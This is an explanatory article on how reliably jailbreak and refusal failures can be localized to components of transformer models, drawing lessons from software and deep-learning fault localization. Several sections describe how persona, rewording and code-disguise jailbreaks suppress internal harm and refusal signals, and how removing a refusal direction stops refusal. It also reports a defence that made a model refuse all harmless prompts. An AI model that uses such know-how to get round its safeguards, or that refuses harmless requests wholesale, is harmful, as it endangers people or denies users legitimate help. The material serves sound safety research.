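# How reliably safety failures can be localized to components inside a neural network

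## What it means to locate a safety failure

Localizing a behaviour in a neural network means assigning it to particular parts of the network. Researchers score each part for how much it has to do with the behaviour and single out the highest-scoring parts. In AI safety, the behaviour is often refusal, which developers train into chat models so that they decline requests they classify as harmful. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets such a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. After a jailbreak works, it is natural to look for where in the network the failure happened and repair the network there.

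The repair relies on an often unstated assumption that the part with the highest score is also the part where a change will help most. That may be true, but "the failure is located here" can mean several different things, and most of them don't determine where to edit.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes the two blocks in each layer. The attention block consists of several attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another. The MLP block, or feed-forward network, works on each position separately. Researchers often describe it as a kind of memory in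 which the first weight matrix detects a pattern in the vector and the second writes out whatever goes with that pattern. A neuron is one unit of this block, with one set of weights for detecting and another for writing.

The blocks do not hand their results straight to each other. Each one adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream, and every later block takes that stream as its input. If x is the stream as it enters a layer, then, leaving out a normalization step,

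x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

and x″ goes on to the next layer. Because the blocks only ever add, a researcher can break the final output down into a contribution from each component, which is a large part of what makes localization feasible. The same design makes it treacherous, since a later component can cancel what an earlier one wrote.

Even a model that is small by current standards has many components where a safety failure might be located. The one used in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) has 32 layers of 32 attention heads, which makes 1,024 heads in addition to the neurons. Researchers also disagree about what size of component to look for. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for finding a model's "safety region". One method picks out single weights, another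 picks rows or columns of weight matrices, and another picks a run of middle layers. Another looks only at LoRA weights, which are small matrices added to a model and trained while its original weights stay fixed.

Some findings concern a direction in the residual stream instead of a component. To find such a direction, a researcher averages the stream's activations over prompts that show a behaviour, averages them over prompts that don't, and subtracts the second average from the first. The researcher can then add the resulting vector to the stream, or remove it, at any layer.

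### Kinds of edit

An edit can change activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a prompt. The researcher might set an attention head's output to zero, scale it up, replace it with the output from a different run, or add a vector to the residual stream. The weights don't change, so the effect ends when the researcher stops intervening.

Changes to the weights last longer. Some methods calculate a small weight change directly, while others use fine-tuning (further training on examples) and restrict it to chosen components. Zhang and colleagues write the restricted update as θ′ = θ + M ⊙ Δθ, where θ is the weights, Δθ is the change found by training, and M is a mask, based on localization, that applies the change only to the chosen components. Training minimizes a loss for the wanted behaviour plus a weighted loss that penalizes changes in behaviour on other tasks. According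 to the survey, if the mask misses the components that matter, training may fall short of its target or shift the behaviour to other components.

A safety edit can also prevent harmful answers while making the model useless. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, compared several defences by attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer. One defence, RepBend, cut the average rate on the model Qwen-2.5-7B from 63% to 2%, but the edited model also refused every harmless prompt in two tests of over-refusal. Any measure of an edit's success therefore has to include refusals of harmless prompts.

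### Four meanings of "located"

When researchers report that refusal is located in some component, they may mean any of these:

1. Readability: a simple classifier, called a probe, can tell from the component's activations whether the model will refuse.
2. Necessity: silencing the component (ablation) makes refusal disappear.
3. Sufficiency: restoring the component's activation in a damaged run, or transplanting it into a run on another prompt, makes refusal appear.
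4. Best edit site: changing this component repairs refusal better than changing any other component would.

The definitions of necessity and sufficiency follow *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field. A researcher can test readability, necessity and sufficiency on one component alone, but testing the claim about the best edit site requires comparing components.

Readability is the easiest to show, but the most readable layer isn't always the best one to edit. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with emotions rather than refusal. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that takes text, audio and images, the probe worked best at layer 27, the last layer. The researchers added a "joy" direction to the residual stream there and used an outside classifier to rate the output text. The probability of joy rose by 0.021, compared with 0.019 for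 a random direction of the same size. An edit of the same kind and strength at layer 18 raised it by 0.152.

That study's headline figure, a 26-fold gap, compares layer 27 with an edit to four layers at once. Between single layers, the gap is about sevenfold on 30 prompts, and the confidence interval around 0.152 just includes zero. The direction of the result is still easy to believe, because hardly anything remains after the last layer to act on the change. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), which is about the errors of medical language models, mentions a starker case among agents that call software tools, in which a probe reached an AUC of 99% (the chance that a score ranks a positive case above a negative one) and the model still failed to act.

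Activations can also predict a behavior without causing it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as an example. Even if a layer's activations predict refusal accurately, an earlier layer may hold some other concept that drives both those activations and the refusal. Editing the later layer may then not change whether the model refuses.

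A component can be necessary for a behavior without controlling its strength, just as a lamp needs a fuse but a better fuse does not make it brighter. Evidence of necessity is therefore limited, even though it comes from an intervention. Ablation also identifies components that matter to nearly everything the model does. In an experiment on the small model Qwen3-1.7B, *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) reports that the 24 highest-scoring of 476 components recovered 2.42 times as much of the effect under study as random ones did, but the result failed a check designed to separate specific from general importance. A score that responds to general importance will produce a small, high-scoring set whether or not anything in the set carries the information in question.

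Ablation can also miss components that matter. If either of two heads can trigger refusal alone, removing one changes nothing, so both score zero. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured this effect in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads. Three of them, the "name movers", contribute most to performance on a task about names, and eight others are known backups. Removing heads one at a time barely distinguished the backups from the rest (AUC 0.60), but they stood out clearly once the three name movers were already gone (AUC 0.94). A backup that scores near zero in the intact model could still be a good place to strengthen a behaviour. The localization can also depend on the method of ablation, such as setting a component to zero or to its average, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) cites several studies in which it did.

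Sufficiency comes closest to what someone editing a model wants, because it involves producing the behaviour and not just breaking it. But restoring an activation and transplanting it are different tests. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, ran both on attention heads in three models of 7 to 8 billion weights. One head in Qwen2.5-7B passed every easier test on problems about adding and subtracting clock times. Silencing the group of five heads it led hurt performance on those problems far more than on others, task information could be read from the heads' activations, and restoring this head's own activation over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage.

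Quirke then moved the head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. But an activation from a control prompt, which asked for subtraction like the target prompt, raised it by 1.338. So the head had carried over general context from the other prompt, and nothing specific to addition.

No head in Quirke's tests passed the transplant test cleanly, though the full test covered only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, and Quirke does not claim that no such head exists. In one positive control, a direction known to carry a task raised the success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. This matters for repair because a jailbreak is a prompt that pushes against refusal, so a component that can start a refusal on a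 neutral prompt may not be able to start one on a jailbreak.

Researchers often blur these distinctions in their papers. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read more strongly than the evidence supported.

### What carries refusal and what went wrong

A component can be necessary for a safety behavior without being the reason that behavior fails. Removing the siren from a smoke alarm would always silence it, but if the alarm stays silent during a fire, the fault may be in the detector or the wire. Most work on localizing refusal starts from prompts that the model refuses correctly. It therefore finds components that refusal depends on, which may not be the ones at fault when the model fails to refuse.

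The best-known result of this kind comes from Arditi and colleagues, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They found a direction in the residual stream by taking the difference between activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Removing that direction stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. They cautioned that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal, or might have no simple interpretation.

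*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) finds a harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's instruction and a separate refusal direction at the last token of the whole prompt, after some formatting tokens. To check that the two have different effects, Zhao and colleagues appended a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. Shifting the residual stream along the harmfulness direction flipped the model's answer to yes. Shifting it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at no, although the same shift makes a model refuse the request when the question isn't added. In some jailbreaks, the harmfulness signal stayed strong while the refusal signal collapsed, so the model detected the harm but failed to refuse.

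In other jailbreaks, the failure appears at a different point. Chua and colleagues measured the harm and refusal signals in Llama-3.1-8B under three families of attack. Attacks that give the model a persona left the harm signal in place but suppressed the refusal signal. Attacks that reword the request suppressed the harm signal. Attacks that disguise the request as computer code suppressed both, so the internal signals were close to those of a benign prompt. The rewording attacks fit the siren analogy poorly, because the refusal signal was active and the model complied anyway. These results are also readings of activations, which do not prove that the missing signal caused the failure.

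Chua and colleagues tried to repair the model by fine-tuning it so that the two signals rise together on harmful prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, this cut the success rate of the rewording attack from 47% to 6%, but that of the code attack only from 35% to 29%. Their explanation is that the training strengthens an existing signal, and the code attack leaves almost none to strengthen. This is some further evidence that one refusal mechanism can fail in several places. A map of the mechanism does not show which of these failures a given jailbreak exploits.

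Joshi and colleagues frame locating a safety failure as a counterfactual question: on a prompt where the model complied, what change in activations would have caused it to refuse? The answer holds for that one run and may not carry over to other prompts. It also may not reveal the original fault, because a change can cause refusal by bypassing the faulty component.

### Measuring predictive value

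Whether localization helps with repair can be measured by its predictive value, which is how well localization scores predict edit success at each site, compared with other sites and random ones. For each candidate site c, s(c) is the localization score and e(c) is the success of an edit there, such as the share of jailbreak prompts that the model refuses afterwards, provided that over-refusal stays under some limit. The edit method has to be the same at every site because e depends on it. Wang and Veitch found that editing high-scoring heads worked much better than editing random ones with a simple edit, but about equally well with an optimized one.

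Write c* for the site with the highest score. Three numbers then describe the forecast:

- rank correlation = the correlation between the sites' ranks by s and their ranks by e
- regret = (highest e at any site) − e(c*)
- gain over random = e(c*) − (average e over all sites)

The rank correlation is 1 if the scores put the sites in exactly the right order, about 0 if they are uninformative, and −1 if they reverse the order. Regret is how much worse the top-scored site is than the best site, and gain is how much better it is than a site picked at random. When an edit changes many units at once, the fair comparison is a layer-matched random control, which changes the same number of units in each layer but picks them at random.

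Here is an invented example, with five layers as the candidate sites.

| Layer | Localization score s | Edit success e |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.20 |

Layer 2 has by far the highest score, and editing it works in 55% of cases. Editing layer 3 would have worked in 90%, so the regret is 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35. The average success rate over the five layers is 2.75 / 5 = 0.55, the same as for layer 2, so the gain over a random choice is zero. A researcher who tested only layer 2 could still report that the localization had led to a working repair.

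The rank correlation, with the tie between layers 1 and 5 averaged, is about 0.36. The scores are of some use, since they correctly put layer 5 joint last, and a researcher who tried the two highest-scoring layers would have found the best one. With only five sites, though, a correlation of that size could easily be luck.

The usual study edits the top-scored site and treats a change in behaviour as support for the localization. This measures e(c*), the effect of editing that site, but not the effect of editing other sites for comparison. An early exception is *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), which compared edit success with scores from causal tracing, a method that restores clean activations in a run on noisy input. For edits to stored facts, the scores predicted very little about edit success beyond what the choice of layer already predicted.

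## How accurately software fault localization finds known bugs

Software engineers have worked for decades on locating faults automatically, and unlike people who study neural networks, they can usually look up the answer. When a developer fixes a bug, the project's history records which lines changed. A researcher can run a localization method on the broken version and see how high it ranks those lines. The researcher can then give the ranking to a repair tool and count the bugs the tool fixes, which tests whether localization predicts successful edits.

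### Scoring statements by the tests that execute them

The most-studied methods are spectrum-based. They need only a program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails. A tool runs each test and records which statements it executed and whether it passed. This record is the "spectrum". The tool then ranks the statements by a suspicion score, which is high for statements that failing tests tend to execute and passing tests tend not to.

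For a statement s, let f be the number of failing tests that execute it, p the number of passing tests that execute it, and F the number of failing tests in all. Two of the best-known formulas are:

Ochiai(s) = f / √(F × (f + p))

DStar(s) = f² / (p + (F − f))

Ochiai reaches its maximum of 1 when all the failing tests execute the statement and no passing test does. DStar's denominator counts the passing tests that execute the statement and the failing tests that don't, since both are evidence that the statement isn't faulty. The exponent on f is usually 2, but researchers can choose others.

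Suppose a shop's program computes a customer's bill in four statements. Members should get 20% off, but the programmer typed 0.9 instead of 0.8 in statement 3.

1. total = sum of the prices
2. total = total − 5 (only for customers with a coupon)
3. total = total × 0.9 (only for members)
4. return total

Three of the six tests use customers without a membership, two of whom have a coupon. These tests pass. Two more tests use members, one with a coupon and one without, and both fail because the bill is wrong. The last test uses a member with an empty basket, and it passes because any discount on zero is zero.

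| Statement | f | p | Ochiai | DStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.82 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

For statement 3, Ochiai is 2 / √(2 × 3) = 0.82 and DStar is 4 / (1 + 0) = 4, so both formulas rank the faulty statement first. Statements 1 and 4 tie because every test executes both. More tests of this kind wouldn't break the tie, because the program can't produce a bill without executing both statements.

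### Scoring statements by changing them

Spectrum-based scores measure the correlation between executing a statement and test failure, while mutation-based localization changes the program and observes the effect on the tests. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a deleted line or a minus sign in place of a plus. It reruns the tests on every mutant and treats a statement as suspicious if changing it affects the failing tests but not the passing ones.

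Two well-known versions of mutation-based fault localization differ in what they count as an effect of a mutation. Metallaxis counts any change in how a failing test fails, even a different error message. It scores each mutant with the Ochiai formula and gives each statement the highest score among its mutants. MUSE scores each mutant by the failing tests it makes pass, minus a penalty for the passing tests it makes fail, and averages these scores over the statement's mutants.

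In the shop example, deleting statement 3 changes the wrong bill in both failing tests and changes nothing in the passing ones. If the error messages include the bill, Metallaxis gives statement 3 the top score of 1. The deletion makes members pay full price, though, so both tests still fail and MUSE gives it no credit. Of all these methods, MUSE comes closest to measuring where an edit would repair the program, since it tries small edits and counts the repairs.

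### Measuring accuracy

Top-k accuracy is the share of bugs whose faulty statement is among the k most suspicious. The EXAM score is the faulty statement's rank divided by the number of statements in the program. This is roughly the share of the code that someone would read to reach the fault by going down the list, so a lower score is better. In the shop example, it is 1/4.

EXAM scores can make a method look more useful than it is. A fault ranked 83rd in a program of 4,408 lines scores below 2%, but few people would read 82 wrong suggestions first. When a fault involves several statements, evaluators must also decide whether finding only one of them counts as finding the fault.

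### Artificial faults and real ones

Researchers had mostly compared these methods on artificial faults that they, their students or a mutation tool had put into working programs. In *Evaluating and improving fault localization*, Pearson, Campos and colleagues (2017) checked whether the results held for real bugs. They used Defects4J, a collection of 395 bugs from six open-source Java programs, each with the developers' fix and at least one test that fails because of the bug.

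The researchers kept 310 of the real bugs for the comparison and made 2,995 artificial ones by mutating the statements that the real fixes had changed. Each artificial bug was therefore in the same place as a real one and was run against the same test suite. They reimplemented seven localization techniques on shared code so that implementation differences wouldn't affect the results, then retested ten claims from earlier papers that one technique was better than another.

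Seven of the ten claims held on the artificial faults, though most of the differences were tiny. None held on the real faults, where four claims showed a significant difference in the opposite direction and six showed no significant difference.

| Technique | Mean EXAM score, artificial faults | Mean EXAM score, real faults |
|---|---|---|
| Metallaxis | 0.0432 | 0.0753 |
| Op2 | 0.0503 | 0.0476 |
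| DStar | 0.0510 | 0.0404 |
| Ochiai | 0.0514 | 0.0405 |
| Barinel | 0.0562 | 0.0416 |
| Tarantula | 0.0569 | 0.0429 |
| MUSE | 0.0781 | 0.2061 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.11, so the order on artificial faults is almost useless for predicting the order on real ones. The spectrum-based techniques differ very little on real faults, so I wouldn't read much into their order. Both mutation-based techniques, Metallaxis and MUSE, clearly did much worse on real faults than on artificial ones.

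A mutation tool can often undo the kind of fault it creates. If the artificial fault turned a plus into a minus, one of the mutants will turn it back, and every test will pass. Pearson and colleagues found that almost no real fault can be reversed by a single mutant, which hurts MUSE most because it depends on finding such reversals. About 10% of the real faults also involve statements that the tool can't mutate. Deleting a return statement, for example, may stop the program from compiling. Those statements go to the bottom of the list, which hurt the mean EXAM score of Metallaxis so much that it came sixth of seven on real faults. It came first when the researchers ranked the techniques on each bug and averaged the ranks.

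The absolute results were modest too. Over all 395 real bugs, DStar ranked at least one faulty statement in the top five for 30%, in the top ten for 39%, and in the top 200 for 82%. It ranked all the faulty statements in the top ten for only 23%. A new hybrid that averages spectrum-based and mutation-based scores ranked at least one faulty statement in the top ten for 45%. In a survey the paper cites, 98% of practitioners said they would find a localization tool useful only if the fault appeared in the top ten.

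### Whether a ranked list helps programmers

Measures like these rest on the assumption that a programmer who reaches the faulty line will recognize the fault and know how to fix it. Parnin and Orso (2011), in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?*, called this "perfect bug understanding" and tested it on graduate students.

In the main experiment, 24 students had 30 minutes for each of two bugs. One was in a Tetris game, where square blocks rose when the player rotated them, and the other was in NanoXML, a library for reading XML files. For the Tetris bug, half of the students had a list ranked by Tarantula, an older spectrum-based formula. The other half had one for the NanoXML bug. Each half used ordinary debugging tools for the bug without a list.

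The list made no significant difference to the average time on either bug. Among the ten students who fixed both bugs, those with the list took an average of 8 minutes 51 seconds to fix the Tetris bug, against 14 minutes 28 seconds for those without it. That difference was significant, but it is fairly weak evidence because the researchers selected this group by its performance in the same experiment.

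Parnin and Orso then gave ten more students lists for both bugs and changed the rank of the faulty line for some of them. They moved the Tetris fault down from 7th to 35th and the NanoXML fault up from 83rd to 16th. Neither change had a significant effect. On NanoXML, the students given the higher rank took longer, 18 minutes 30 seconds against 15 minutes 12 seconds. With so few students, the experiment could only have detected a very large effect. But click records suggest that rank might matter little because students jumped around the list instead of going down it. Four of those with the lowered Tetris fault reached it through the third-ranked line, which was in the same function.

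Recognizing the fault was also hard. In the main experiment, according to the records, ten students clicked on the faulty line, but only one stopped using the list then. The other nine kept using it for another ten minutes on average.

The list may instead have helped students avoid fixes that removed a failure without correcting its cause. Several students without the list stopped the Tetris failure by changing the code that rotates blocks, but left the real fault, a wrong setting for the square block, in place. No student with the list did this. However, the study covered only two bugs in unfamiliar code, and the NanoXML bug came with an error trace that already gave students a place to start.

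### Whether better localization gives better repair

An automated repair tool typically goes down the ranked list, tries changes at each place, and stops when all the tests pass, so rank should matter more to it than to a person who skips around. In *Using automated program repair for evaluating the effectiveness of fault localization techniques* (2013), Qi, Mao and colleagues proposed judging localization techniques by their NCP score, the number of candidate patches a repair tool generates before it finds one that passes the tests. They compared 15 techniques on 11 programs with real failures, and the techniques that had done well in earlier studies did no better by this measure. Jaccard, which scores a statement by the overlap between the tests that execute it and the tests that fail, did best.

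A patch can pass the tests and still be wrong, which the NCP score does not detect. In *You Cannot Fix What You Cannot Find!*, Liu, Koyuncu and colleagues (2018) separated "plausible" patches, which pass all the tests, from correct ones, which are equivalent to the developers' own. They first ran the most common localization set-up, Ochiai with the GZoltar tool, on the 395 bugs in Defects4J. For 132 bugs, no faulty line appeared in the ranked list, and a faulty line came first for only 45. Six other formulas ranked a faulty line first for between 39 and 45 bugs.

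They then built kPAR, a simple repair tool that tries six common patterns of human-written patches, and gave it increasingly precise information about the fault's location.

| Information given to kPAR | Bugs with a plausible patch | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked list only | 49 | 18 |
| List restricted to the faulty files | 48 | 22 |
| List restricted to the faulty methods | 49 | 23 |
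| Exact faulty lines | 55 | 36 |

This experiment changed only the localization and kept the bugs and the repair tool the same. That makes it more informative than a correlation between localization and repair, which could arise because easy bugs are easier both to locate and to fix. Exact locations doubled the number of correct patches, but 359 of the 395 bugs still had no correct patch, so this tool's main obstacle was producing the right edit rather than finding where to make it.

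kPAR produced about as many plausible patches with the ranked list alone as with the exact lines, but 37% were correct with the list, compared with 65% with the exact lines. The share was lower with the list partly because kPAR sometimes found a change in the wrong place that happened to pass all the tests, and stopped there. An edit to a neural network could similarly pass a refusal benchmark without repairing whatever made the jailbreak work.

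Even these results may be too favourable. *Comparing Developer-Provided to User-Provided Tests for Fault Localization and Automated Program Repair* (Just, Parnin and colleagues, 2018) found that repair tools took longer and produced fewer correct patches with users' tests than with developers' tests.

### Several right places to fix one bug

The developers' fix is not always the only correct one. Suppose someone has corrected the discount in the shop example, but a coupon for 5 on a basket worth 3 gives a bill of −2. A programmer can correctly stop the total from going below zero either in statement 2, where the coupon comes off, or in statement 4, just before the program returns the bill. If one of the two coupon-only tests has the small basket and is the only test to fail, Ochiai gives statement 2 a score of 0.58 and statement 4 a score of 0.41. Statement 1 also gets 0.41, even though no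 sensible repair is possible there, because the scores measure only how involved a statement is in the failure.

Pearson and colleagues describe a real bug, Closure-15, in which a series of checks was missing one. The developers added the missing check at one point, but it would have worked equally well at two others, so the researchers counted any of the three as a correct localization. In about 30% of cases in Defects4J, the fix only adds new code, and the broken program contains no faulty statement.

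For *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?* (2017), Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues paid 12 people, 11 of them professional software engineers, to diagnose and fix 27 real bugs in the command-line programs find and grep. On average, 10 of the 12 gave essentially the same diagnosis, and for most bugs more than three quarters named the same location as the most relevant. But a typical diagnosis referred to about ten statements, in three or four separate regions of the code.

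Participants agreed less on the repair. Knowing the cause narrowed the options but left several good places to edit the code. For 18 of the 27 bugs, at least one correct fix differed in concept from the original developers' fix. In one bug, the find command was supposed to list files less than two days old but listed files exactly two days old instead. A function read the minus sign in the user's request and moved a pointer past it, so a second call to the function missed the sign. Participants fixed this by giving the function a copy of the pointer, moving the pointer back afterwards, or passing a copy at a different call.

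A correct diagnosis did not always lead to a correct patch. Of the 290 patches, 97% passed the test for the bug, but Böhme and colleagues judged only 63% correct after reviewing the code. More than half of the incorrect patches broke something that had worked before.

### Localization by language models

Language models can localize faults by reading the code, which avoids some limits of the older methods. *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025) describes two such systems. LLMAO adds a small trained component to a language model and needs no tests. AutoFL locates the bug and explains how it occurs.

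Better localization of this kind has not reliably led to better repair. *From Finding to Fixing* (2026) tested six recent localization methods with three language models as repair agents, on Defects4J and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python projects. Over 16,248 repair attempts, the methods did not consistently raise the success rate, and the more accurate ones did not consistently help more. Accurate locations cut the amount of text the agents processed during repair by up to 39.2%, but the localization methods often processed more text than they saved. Descriptions of the bug's cause improved repair beyond what locations alone achieved, which fits Parnin and Orso's finding that seeing the faulty line is often not enough.

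Very precise locations can hinder repair. *RGFL* (2026) corrected a system's localization in steps, supplying the right file, then the right function or class, then the right line. Correcting the file gave the largest benefit per bug. For some bugs, naming the exact function or class seemed to make repair less likely than naming only the file. In one bug from the web framework Django, the fix added a new method, so pointing the model to existing code made it focus too narrowly.

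A localized edit might succeed just because it is small, and any second attempt might succeed by luck. To account for both possibilities, Jha (2026), in *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, compared localized edits with edits of the same length at random places and with fresh attempts at the whole solution. The study used 488 failed solutions and models with 24 to 32 billion weights. Only 9.0% of the failed solutions had a visible failing test that spectrum-based localization could use, mainly because many wrong solutions passed every visible test. Localized edits also did worse than fresh attempts, even when Jha widened the typical edit from one line to five.

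Exact locations helped kPAR a lot, while localization gave language-model agents no consistent gain. This is probably because kPAR has only six fix patterns and can't search for the fault itself, whereas an agent can read the surrounding code and revise its approach. Wang and Veitch likewise found that localizing to attention heads helped a simple edit but hardly helped an optimized one. Localization seems to help less when the repair method is already capable without it.

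### What carries over to neural networks

Measuring the predictive value of localization in a neural network requires both a fixed repair method, as Liu and colleagues used, and random edits as a control, as Jha used. The warning about artificial faults also applies to networks. If researchers plant a fault using a method that resembles their localization or repair method, their results may not hold for faults that arise in ordinary training.

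The scores are harder to transfer because every attention head and MLP block in a standard transformer runs on every prompt. If "executed" means "ran", all of them get the same f and p, so they tie, like statements 1 and 4 in the shop example. Tools for finding faults in deep-learning programs therefore need another measure of a component's involvement, such as how strongly it activates.

Trained weights also have no recorded fix. Fine-tuning may repair a failure to refuse, but it can change many weights slightly, and another training run might repair the same failure with different changes, so there is no agreed fault location to compare a localization with. Models also lack a full specification of correct behavior. The shop's bill is either right or wrong, but people disagree about which requests a model should refuse, and a benchmark covers only a small sample of possible requests.

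The effects of editing weights are also harder to contain than those of editing code. The program runs statement 3 only for members, so changing it affects no one else. But changing an attention head can affect any prompt, so there is always a risk that the model will start refusing harmless ones.

Some safety failures may have no faulty component. If a jailbreak works because the model's safety training never covered such prompts, the failure is more like missing code than a faulty line. Localization could then at most suggest where to add the missing behaviour, and several places might work.

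## Fault localization tools built for neural networks

Researchers have adapted fault localization both to the programs that train neural networks and to the trained networks themselves. A training program has settings such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and the loss function (the measure of error that training tries to reduce). If a bad setting makes the network learn poorly, the developer can change it and train again. A trained network has no such settings, so tools attribute its errors to neurons or weights and change those directly.

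Repairing refusal is mostly a problem of the trained network. But training programs are easier to study, because someone has usually recorded a fix.

### Faults in the training program

*DeepLocalize* (Wardat, Le and Rajan, 2021) is an early tool for finding faults in programs that train neural networks. It monitors values such as each layer's output and the changes to the weights during training, and stops when it finds a symptom such as an invalid number or weights that no longer change. It then reports the layer and the stage of training where the symptom appeared. On 40 faulty programs from Stack Overflow and GitHub, it detected a fault in 34 and localized it in 21. The best debugging aid built into Keras, a popular library for building networks, detected 32 and localized none.

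A symptom can appear in a different place from the setting that needs changing. In one program from Stack Overflow, the developer had chosen the wrong loss function and left out two layers' activation functions, which turn a neuron's total input into its output. DeepLocalize pointed to the second layer, which did lack an activation function, but the developer still had to work back from there to the loss function on a different line.

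*An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (Humbatova, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared four later tools. DeepDiagnosis extends DeepLocalize with more symptoms and suggested fixes. UMLAUT combines monitoring with checks on the settings, and Neuralint checks the program against 23 rules without training anything. DeepFD uses classifiers trained on runs of deliberately broken programs.

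The researchers tested the tools on 22 faults. Nine were real faults from Stack Overflow, the only ones in a collection of 58 that could be reliably reproduced. A mutation tool created each of the other 13 by changing one setting in a working program. For each fault, recall is the share of the settings in the recorded fix that a tool identifies, and precision is the share of the settings it identifies that belong to the fix.

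No tool did well. DeepFD had the best average recall, 0.31, and Neuralint had the best average precision, 0.23. For 20 of the 22 programs, UMLAUT suggested ending the network with softmax, a standard step that turns the network's outputs into probabilities. The researchers excluded these suggestions from the scoring because about three quarters of those programs already ended with softmax.

The study has no random-guess baseline, but one can be calculated for DeepFD from the published outputs. DeepFD can report only five types of setting, and its lists contained up to four of them. Random lists of the same lengths, drawn from the same five types, would have an average recall of about 0.37, compared with DeepFD's 0.31. With so few faults, that difference means little, but there is no sign that DeepFD, the best tool, beat chance.

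### Counting more than one fix

A low score could also be due to an overly strict evaluation, since a network that learns poorly can often be improved in several ways. Humbatova and colleagues therefore searched for other fixes with a method they call neutrality analysis. It borrows the idea of a "neutral" mutation, a change to a program that does not alter its behaviour on the tests.

The search starts from the faulty program and tries every change to a single setting. It trains each changed version ten times and averages the results, because two training runs with the same settings can end differently. Any version that does at least as well as the recorded fix counts as an alternative fix. The search then continues from the five best versions that are no worse than the program they came from. It changes one more setting each time and runs for up to 48 hours.

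It found alternative fixes for 18 of the 22 faults, with an average of 69 for the injected faults and 28 for the real ones. The researchers then compared each tool's output with the accepted fix it matched best.

| Tool | Recall, recorded fix only | Precision, recorded fix only | Recall, with alternatives | Precision, with alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFD | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
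| Neuralint | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| UMLAUT | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| DeepDiagnosis | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

A tool can get one of the higher scores without finding the component that was changed. In one case, the mutation tool had changed an activation function in a network that sorts news stories, and Neuralint flagged the loss function instead. Its recall was 0 when only the recorded fix counted, but 1 when alternative fixes were accepted, because changing the loss function also restores the network's accuracy.

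Neuralint's answer was right for someone who only wants a working network, so a score of 0 understates how useful the tool is. But it misidentified the cause of the failure, because the mutation tool had introduced the fault somewhere other than the loss function. Counting every working repair as correct therefore tests whether a change at a site would help, rather than whether that site caused the failure. If changes at several sites in a language model can restore refusal, a study of safety edits also has to choose which of these two claims to test.

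A tool is also more likely to satisfy the weaker claim by luck. One fault in a network that classifies handwritten digits had 291 accepted alternatives, and a tool needed to match only one of them. Unless random guesses are scored the same way, it is hard to tell how much of DeepFD's rise from 0.31 to 0.61 is due to luck.

A newer evaluation by the same group, *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025), also tested GPT-4 on the 22 programs. GPT-4's recall was 0.84 against the recorded fixes and 0.91 when alternative fixes also counted. Its precision was only 0.39 and 0.46, because it typically listed six or seven possible problems. It named every injected fault, but its recall on the real faults was 0.62 against the recorded fixes. Even that figure may be inflated, since the real faults come from public posts that GPT-4 could have seen in training.

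Kim and colleagues also tested repair on 30 faults. They asked GPT-4 for better settings without telling it where the fault was, and its median repair recovered as much performance as the recorded fix. In an early trial, telling it which settings were faulty had made little difference. Random search recovered a median of 55%, compared with 18% for AutoTrainer, a tool that diagnoses a symptom and applies a matching remedy.

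On the injected faults, repairs by GPT models contained an average of only 18% of the changes in the recorded fix, but 92% when alternative fixes also counted. The repairs were good, but they were mostly in places other than the original fault.

### Suspicious neurons

A trained network has no recorded fix to check a localization against. Sohn, Kang and Yoo (*Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, 2019) ask whether such a network can contain a "fault" at all. Programmers introduce faults when they write code, whereas a network's errors emerge from training, and its developers expect some of them. Researchers who localize errors to neurons or weights therefore need another way to check their results.

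*DeepFault* (Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen, 2019) applies suspiciousness scores from software fault localization to neurons. It counts a neuron as active when its activation exceeds a threshold, rather than whenever it runs. For each neuron in the hidden layers (those between input and output), DeepFault counts how often it was active and inactive when the network was right and when it was wrong. It then computes scores from these four counts with the Tarantula, Ochiai and DStar formulas. Suppose a network misclassifies 50 images, and a neuron is active on 40 of those and on 60 images that the network gets right. Its Ochiai score is 40 / √(50 × 100) = 0.57.

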